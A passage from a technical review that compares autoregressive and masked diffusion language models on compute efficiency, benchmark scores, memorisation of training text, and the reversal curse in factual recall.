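where $\sigma_i$ is now the hidden position at which the model's best guess has the highest probability. After each step the tester reveals the true word there, whatever the model guessed. The choice of the next position depends only on words already revealed, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. This makes the result a true probability, directly comparable with an autoregressive model's.

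### The compute multiple

Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models of ten kinds, with between 19 million and 2.1 billion parameters. They used five compute budgets, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. At a fixed budget a small model can train on many tokens and a large one on few, and the lowest loss lies somewhere between. For each kind of model and each budget, they trained 7 to 10 sizes, fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of size, and took the bottom of the curve as the best loss for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the best losses:

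$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

$C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each kind of model. For the autoregressive model, $a$ is 40.95 and $\alpha$ is −0.0618, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 13%.

At $10^{20}$ operations, the plain masked diffusion model reached an exact loss of about 2.78 per token. The autoregressive curve reaches the same loss at about $7.8\times10^{18}$ operations, which gives the compute multiple of 12.8. With the full budget, the autoregressive model's loss was about 2.38, so it gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability on average. This moderate difference corresponds to a large compute multiple because loss falls slowly with compute.

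| Model | Multiple, random-order score | Multiple, exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, single stack | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, encoder-decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, encoder-decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, encoder-decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The first row reproduces the old estimate fairly well when the scoring is the same. Exact scoring removes about a third of the gap with no change to the model, and the rest of the improvement comes from the model's design. Working in blocks lowers the compute multiple, even though each training step of a single-stack block model takes about twice as much compute. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language. The encoder-decoder saves compute by using one part of the network to process finished text and the other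 to fill in masks. Even with blocks of four tokens, which are close to autoregressive modelling, the diffusion model needed three times the compute.

The gap also held when an autoregressive model and two of the encoder-decoders were trained at a budget three times larger than any in the fit. But each model used only one random seed, and all are small by 2026 standards.

None of this measures knowledge directly, because the loss is an average over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens depend on a fact. A model could be worse at grammar and punctuation but learn just as many facts, or learn fewer facts but be just as good at grammar and punctuation.

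### Science questions at matched compute

Wang and colleagues also tested the best model of each kind on eight benchmarks. Three contain science questions with four possible answers, and these come nearest to a test of knowledge. For each question the model ranked the answers by probability. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Compute | ARC-easy | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
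| Autoregressive | $10^{20}$ | 42.9 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| Autoregressive | $3\times10^{19}$ | 40.4 | 27.2 | 65.9 |
| Autoregressive | $10^{19}$ | 37.7 | 27.4 | 60.6 |
| Masked diffusion, whole text | $10^{20}$ | 39.2 | 26.8 | 68.5 |
| Blocks of 32, single stack | $10^{20}$ | 40.3 | 24.8 | 72.5 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | $10^{20}$ | 38.4 | 29.0 | 72.2 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | $10^{20}$ | 41.9 | 27.4 | 69.5 |

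With equal compute, the autoregressive model scored 3 to 4 points higher than the plain diffusion model on each of the three tests. The standard error of a single score is up to 2 points, so a gap of that size on one test could be chance, but the autoregressive model was ahead on all three. Each model is the best size for its compute budget, so the table compares models at equal compute, not at equal parameter count.

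Based on its loss, the diffusion model should perform like an autoregressive model with about a thirteenth of its compute. Averaged over the three tests, however, it scored about the same as the autoregressive model with $3\times10^{19}$ operations, so its compute multiple was roughly 3 rather than 13. Much of the difference comes from SciQ, which usually supplies a short supporting passage and so tests reading as well as recall. Without SciQ the multiple is nearer 7. These figures rest on a few noisy scores, but they suggest that the loss-based multiple overstates the diffusion model's disadvantage on science questions.

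### When text is scarce

The compute comparisons assume that fresh text is plentiful, but masked diffusion can outperform autoregressive training when it is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models trained on corpora of different sizes for different numbers of passes. The diffusion models reached a lower loss on unseen text when data was limited, and they also did better on other tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, Ni and colleagues also found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) that masked diffusion overtakes autoregressive training with enough passes over the same text.

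*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* gives the variety of token orders as the cause. On every pass through "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", an autoregressive model predicts "Warsaw" from the same five words. A masked diffusion model may predict it from "Marie Curie" alone on one pass and from "born in" on another. The sentence gives the autoregressive model 6 different predictions and the diffusion model 6 × 2⁵ = 192, because the diffusion model can predict each word from any selection of the other five. With repetition, the autoregressive model soon stops learning anything general and begins to memorise the text.

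Vicentino's *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (March 2026) shows this happening in a small experiment that trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The autoregressive model's loss on unseen stories was lowest after about four and a half passes through the data and then rose. The diffusion model was still improving when training stopped, after about six and a half passes. The two losses are computed over different predictions, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once.

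Vicentino measured loss and variety, not knowledge. Of 1,000 stories from the autoregressive model, 99.8% began with "Once". The diffusion model's openings were far more varied, but it occasionally made grammatical errors.

A lower loss on unseen text doesn't mean that a model has learned more facts from its training text. Knowledge probes test facts the model has read, and a model that has begun to memorise may have stored them more firmly. Whether it can use them is less certain, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies showed. Counting the correct answers from both kinds of model after many passes over a small corpus would settle which effect is stronger.

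### Reciting training text

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation directly in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They trained an autoregressive and a masked diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokenizer and compute budget. They then trained both models and LLaDA-8B for one pass over a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

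Luo and colleagues gave a model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number and measured the probability $q$ that it would produce the exact continuation in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$, and they counted an item as memorised if this chance reached 50% within 10,000 attempts. This standard is generous, since a model meets it by succeeding about once in 14,000 tries.

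| Model | Filling method | Email addresses (of 3,000) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion | one token at a time | 213 | 5 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion | all at once | 0 | 0 |
| Masked diffusion, 1.1 billion | one token at a time | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | all at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | one token at a time | 179 | 23 |

The autoregressive model recited 13 times as many addresses as its diffusion counterpart. LLaDA-8B came close to the autoregressive model only with seven times the parameters and about 150 times the training tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking breaks up the long runs of text that a model would need to memorise, whereas next-word prediction directly trains the skill being tested. The diffusion model may also just have learned less overall, since it has a higher loss at equal compute.

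The number of addresses recovered from LLaDA varied twentyfold with the method used to fill its masks. Luo and colleagues prove that, if correct context never makes a hidden token harder to recover, filling the masks in finer steps never lowers the chance of an exact match. The filling method therefore matters for any test of a masked model's memory, including the questions GBERT had to answer by filling all its masks at once.

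The result shows that next-word prediction makes a model memorize strings of text more readily. Because reciting text is different from knowing facts, it doesn't show how many facts either model could give when asked an ordinary question.

### Knowledge probes on matched pairs

Researchers have run a few probes on closely matched models. For factual knowledge, the Ettin pairs were tested on TriviaQA, and Allen-Zhu and Li asked GBERT and its GPT-2 counterpart questions about invented people. In both tests, the models trained on next-word prediction did better. For conceptual knowledge, the 2025 BabyLM baselines, another matched pair, were tested on COMPS, but both models scored close to chance.

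A better test wouldn't require training new models, because Ettin's release includes the weights, the training text in its original order, and more than 200 checkpoints from different stages of training. Running BEAR and COMPS, which suit both encoders and decoders, on every Ettin pair would show whether the decoder's advantage on TriviaQA persists when a model only has to recognise the right answer. Testing the checkpoints would also show whether an encoder falls behind early, when it has made few predictions, and catches up later.

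## Whether objectives differ in the amount of knowledge or in the direction of recall

A model's ability to recall a fact can depend on which end of the fact the question starts from, but the tests so far have treated each fact as either known or unknown. For example, a model trained on next-word prediction may name Tom Cruise's mother when asked about him but fail to name him when asked about her. If masked models avoid this problem, they could answer more questions without having learned more facts.

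### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They invented celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 wordings of each that kept the order. Then they asked new questions in both directions. These are the percentages of exact answers from the version with 175 billion parameters:

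| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set, so it hadn't learned even a weak version of the reversed fact. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did the same. Training on facts about other celebrities in both orders didn't help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times as large. But models can reverse a statement that appears in their prompt, so the failure comes from what training stores in the weights, not from an inability to make the inference.

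Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect on real-world facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what data GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. The original Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

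### What next-word prediction never trains

For a text of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the autoregressive loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(x_1) - \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

Neither term contains $p_\theta(x_1 \mid x_2)$, the probability that a reversed question depends on. In principle the two terms determine it, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x_1 \mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\sum_{x} p(x)\,p(x_2 \mid x)}.$$

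But the network doesn't do this calculation, which would require trying every possible first token. It computes its prediction directly from $x_2$, with weights that were never trained to produce $x_1$ from $x_2$. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington strengthens the prediction of the film from her name. It also teaches the model to predict "Daphne", but only from the text before the sentence.

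Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove a version of this for a network with one attention layer, building on work by Zhu and colleagues. Let $Y_{B,A}$ be how strongly an input token $A$ raises the score of $B$ as the prediction. Learning to predict $B$ from $A$ raises $Y_{B,A}$, but the gradient is zero for every entry of $Y$ with $B$ as the input. If the entries start at zero, the probability of $B$ given $A$ approaches 1, while the probability of $A$ given $B$ stays at $1/|\mathcal{V}|$, the same as a random guess from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The proof doesn't strictly apply to real networks, which have many layers and share weights between facts, but it predicts the near-zero scores that Berglund and colleagues found.

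A model can still learn both directions if its training text states the fact both ways. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even trillions of tokens may state many facts in only one order, because most facts come up rarely, as Zipf's law predicts. The paper proposes training on every text twice, once as written and once reversed, with names kept intact.

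### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem. The chain rule can break the probability of a text into predictions in any order. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such orders, so the six words of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" have 720. With true probabilities, every order gives the same product. A model suffers from the factorization curse if the product changes when it predicts the tokens in an order $\sigma$ that differs from its training order $\sigma_0$:

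$$\prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}).$$

Here $\sigma(t)$ is the position predicted at step $t$, and $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ are the tokens already predicted. Taken literally, this condition covers nearly every trained network, since no two products will match exactly. The important quantity is how much worse the model does in the new order.

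They propose training on all the orders by masking at all rates, as masked diffusion does. They compared this with next-word prediction, next-word prediction on both normal and token-reversed text, and masking at a fixed rate. In the simplest test, the models memorised pairs of two-token keys and values, then had to give the value for a key (forward) or the key for a value (backward). A second test used biographies of 10,000 invented people and asked for a birth date given a name, or the reverse. The third used real Wikipedia passages that mention one entity before another. The table gives the percentage of exact answers, forward then backward.

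| Test | Next word | Next word, also on reversed text | Masking, fixed rate | Masking, all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 21 / 22 | 100 / 100 |
| Biographies | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | at most 8 / at most 8 | 100 / 68 |
| Wikipedia | 14 / 4.3 | | 3.4 / 2.7 | 11 / 7.9 |

Reversing the text token by token fails because the model learns to write names from the last token to the first. Reversing the order of the names but keeping each one intact solves the first test, but it requires a program to find the names. A model trained this way also got the relation backwards in 44% of cases on a test of one-way relations, such as who is whose child, although adding a marker to the reversed texts fixed this.

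Models trained with fixed-rate masking recall facts about equally badly in both directions. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons. First, as with GBERT and cities, the visible part of a name gives away the rest. Second, the model always trains with the same share of the text missing, so it does poorly when it has to write an answer of a different length. Raising the fixed rate to 40% or 85% didn't reliably help. With a variable rate, training sometimes hides an entire name and leaves the rest of the sentence visible, which is what a backward question requires.

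The variable rate makes training slower. On the biographies, forward accuracy levelled off early, but backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps. Kitouni and colleagues think this is because the model has to learn to predict every part of a text from every other part, which is much harder than predicting the next token.

The Wikipedia results are the most relevant to the amount of knowledge. The three models in that row trained from scratch on the same passages and had about 108 million parameters each. Next-word prediction did better forward and variable-rate masking did better backward, but both averaged a little over 9% across the two directions. They therefore answered about the same number of questions, but different ones. In another version of the test, the training questions could include the same fact asked in the opposite direction. There, variable-rate masking scored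 66% forward and 46% backward, against 28% and 6.2% for next-word prediction. Apparently it could learn a fact from a question in one direction and use it in the other.

### Reversed poems and reversed facts in LLaDA

The best-known large-scale test involves LLaDA-8B. *Large Language Diffusion Models* reports results for it and two other instruction-tuned models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The models had to supply the next line or the previous one, with no further training.

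| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (autoregressive) | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's scores are much more even across the two directions, but the paper's claim that it wins on previous lines "by a large margin" is too strong. It leads GPT-4o by 8 points and Qwen by 4, and with 496 pairs each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead over Qwen could be chance. LLaDA is also 27 points behind Qwen on next lines and has the lowest average over both directions. Because LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion, the difference in total recall is weak evidence about the objectives.

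Jeon and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning several models on the same facts in one direction and asking about them in both. These are their results on facts from T-REx, one of LAMA's sources:

| Model | Objective | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream-7B | masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | autoregressive | 87.3 | 2.8 |
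| Qwen2.5 7B | autoregressive | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | autoregressive | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The reversal curse therefore persists in newer autoregressive models, including Qwen-3.5, which can reason before it answers. Dream's developers built it from an autoregressive model, and Jeon and colleagues suspect that Dream kept some of that model's left-to-right bias.

Masked diffusion doesn't remove the difficulty of recalling facts in reverse. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions in the same direction. LLaDA answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9%. He, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the training data and to the splitting of names, which was involved in 27% of the errors. But LLaDA scored only 24.5% on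 "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent as the training text does, so much of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the direction. Masking whole names and adding some reversed facts and examples of inverse relations raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by only 3 points.

### Masked fine-tuning of decoder-only models

These comparisons don't show whether the advantage comes from the masked objective or from attention in both directions. Early evidence suggested it was the objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions about invented people, while Llama answered none.

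Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, separated the two by keeping the causal mask. They gave an autoregressive model a copy of a text with random tokens hidden, followed by the complete text, and used the ordinary next-word loss to train it to write the complete text. If the copy hides a person's name but shows her employer, the model has to produce the name after seeing the employer. Each pass hides different tokens, so one text provides many different predictions.

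The test used 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, which the models had barely seen. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Model and training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original text | 12.1 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 28.2 |
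| Llama 3.1 8B, with paraphrases | 96.2 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked fine-tuning | 97.1 | 59.8 | 98.0 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, original text | 89.2 | 69.6 | 90.8 | 77.8 |

A causal mask doesn't prevent a model from learning to answer backward questions, since masked fine-tuning made Llama about as good at them as LLaDA, and better on the Wikipedia articles. The direction of recall depends on what the model has to predict and from which context. The paraphrases in the table keep the original order of information, but a second set for the Wikipedia articles changed the order and raised Llama's backward score to 62.8%, which also supports this. Reversing the texts with names kept intact, as Golovneva and colleagues recommend, gave only 1.1% on the backward biography questions and 42.5% on the backward Wikipedia ones.

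Masked fine-tuning also improved the forward scores, most of all without paraphrases, so Llama learned more usable facts from the same text as well as a second direction of recall. But Pan and colleagues report the best result from each training run, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. The texts were also few enough that a model with 8 billion parameters could easily store them.

### One fact, two entries

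*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. It compares next-word prediction, masked language modelling and Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning on four datasets. In each, the models trained on some facts in both directions, so they could learn how the relations reverse, but on the test facts in the forward direction only.

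The first dataset, Simple Reversal, consists of facts made of three tokens: a source, a relation and a target. Small networks were trained on it from scratch. It has 1,000 entities, 20 relations and their inverses, and only 200 of its 40,000 sequences served as test questions. Nonsense Entities has sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fictional Celebrity uses the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' study. The fourth dataset, a hierarchy of made-up animals, is missing from the accuracy table because the main experiment isn't well defined for it.

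Next-word prediction scored near 0% on the reversed questions. The other two methods did much better, as long as they sometimes had to predict the source:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Decoder-only, masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

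Only the first row compares similar models, and there the two methods scored about the same. In the other two rows, the masked model was BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, and the decoder-only model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion. These models also differ in age, pretraining text and vocabulary, so the 40-point gaps can't be attributed to the objective.

BERT's 86.4% on names such as Daphne Barrington is surprising, because Kitouni and colleagues found that fixed-rate masking failed on names that span several tokens, and BERT trained here with its usual 15% masking rate. Repetition may explain the difference. BERT was already pretrained and trained for 100,000 more steps on a very small dataset, so even if masking hid a whole name in only one pass out of fifty, it would do so many times.

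The last column shows that when training never hid the source, the models still learned to predict the relation and the target but couldn't answer any reversed questions. In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the source and the relation but never the target. The masked model then scored 0% on the ordinary forward question, so seeing the target at every training step had not taught it to produce the target.

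Models had to predict the source during training to reverse facts, but this was not always enough. On Simple Reversal, the decoder-only model reversed at least some facts if training sometimes hid the source. The masked model reversed facts reliably only when training hid both the source and the target.

They then tested whether the models had stored each fact once, in a form that works in both directions, or once for each direction. They recorded vectors from the feed-forward part of each layer, which other researchers describe as a kind of memory, when the model was about to give the answer. For 20 facts, the vector for "A > B" was far from the vector for the reverse, "B < A". With masked training, the vector for the reverse looked like that of an unrelated fact.

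Two vectors can be far apart and still have a fixed relationship, as when "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman". To check for such a relationship between facts and their reversals, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reversed fact from the vector for the original. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. The classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts in the decoder-only model, or from other facts about the same source in the masked model. The researchers conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries.

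The evidence is suggestive but limited. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, as the researchers acknowledge. The vectors are also taken just before the model outputs its answer, which is Barrington in one case and the film in the other, so they would probably differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. The two measurements also give conflicting results on how the entries are organised. The distances suggest that the decoder-only model groups facts by source more strongly, while the classifier suggests that the masked model does.

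Given "glon are more dangerous than", which reverses the meaning of the training sentence, the models never answered "femp", so they had not simply learned that the two words go together.

This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which masked models share storage between directions. When training hides the first word of "A is B", it raises the entry $Y_{A,B}$, the strength with which $B$ predicts $A$. The reversed question "B is ___" also requires predicting $A$ from $B$, so it uses the same entry, even though $B$ is now on the other side of the gap. Predicting $B$ from $A$ uses a different entry, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training fills in both entries, while next-word prediction fills in only one.

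The theory also predicts that the entry works on both sides of the gap only if the network represents word order in its attention weights and not in the word vectors. Jeon and colleagues tested this in one-layer masked models trained on ten-token sequences in one order only. Accuracy on the reverse order was 11.5% with BERT's type of position vectors, 43.1% with LLaDA's, and 99.8% with a third type, ALiBi. An autoregressive model scored 0%. So the objective makes reversal possible, and the architecture has a large effect on how well it works.

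### More directions or more facts

If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, "how much it knows" can mean the number of facts or the number of questions it can answer about them. A masked model that can recall Uganda from Kampala and Kampala from Uganda knows one fact and can answer two questions about it. An autoregressive model that read the fact in one order knows the same fact but can answer only one of the questions. The masked model therefore scores higher on a test with questions in both directions, though it has not learned more facts.

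Storing a fact in a second direction may also use capacity. Suppose a network can hold a million associations of the form "given this, produce that". Next-word prediction could store a million facts in one direction, and masked training could store half a million in both. The autoregressive model would then answer more questions correctly when they follow the order of its training text, and the two would score the same when the direction is random. This is an inference that none of these studies tests. They all use at most tens of thousands of facts, probably too few to fill the networks they train. A test could train matched models on more and more invented people until recall fails, with questions about each person in both directions.

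Some results fit a trade-off between forward and backward recall. On Kitouni and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the two objectives had about the same average, with masked training better at backward recall and worse at forward recall. LLaDA is also much worse than Qwen at recalling the next line of a poem. But slower learning would explain both results equally well, because a masked model has many more kinds of prediction to learn and needs several times the compute to reach the same loss. Pan and colleagues' results are evidence against a trade-off, since masked fine-tuning improved recall in both directions at once. However, they used so few texts that the network could improve in one direction without getting worse in the other.

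The direction of recall may also affect the comparisons on BEAR. The pseudo-log-likelihood used for masked models counts the link between Kampala and Uganda in both directions, while an autoregressive model's score counts it in only one. This difference could explain part of the masked models' small lead, even if the models had learned the same facts.
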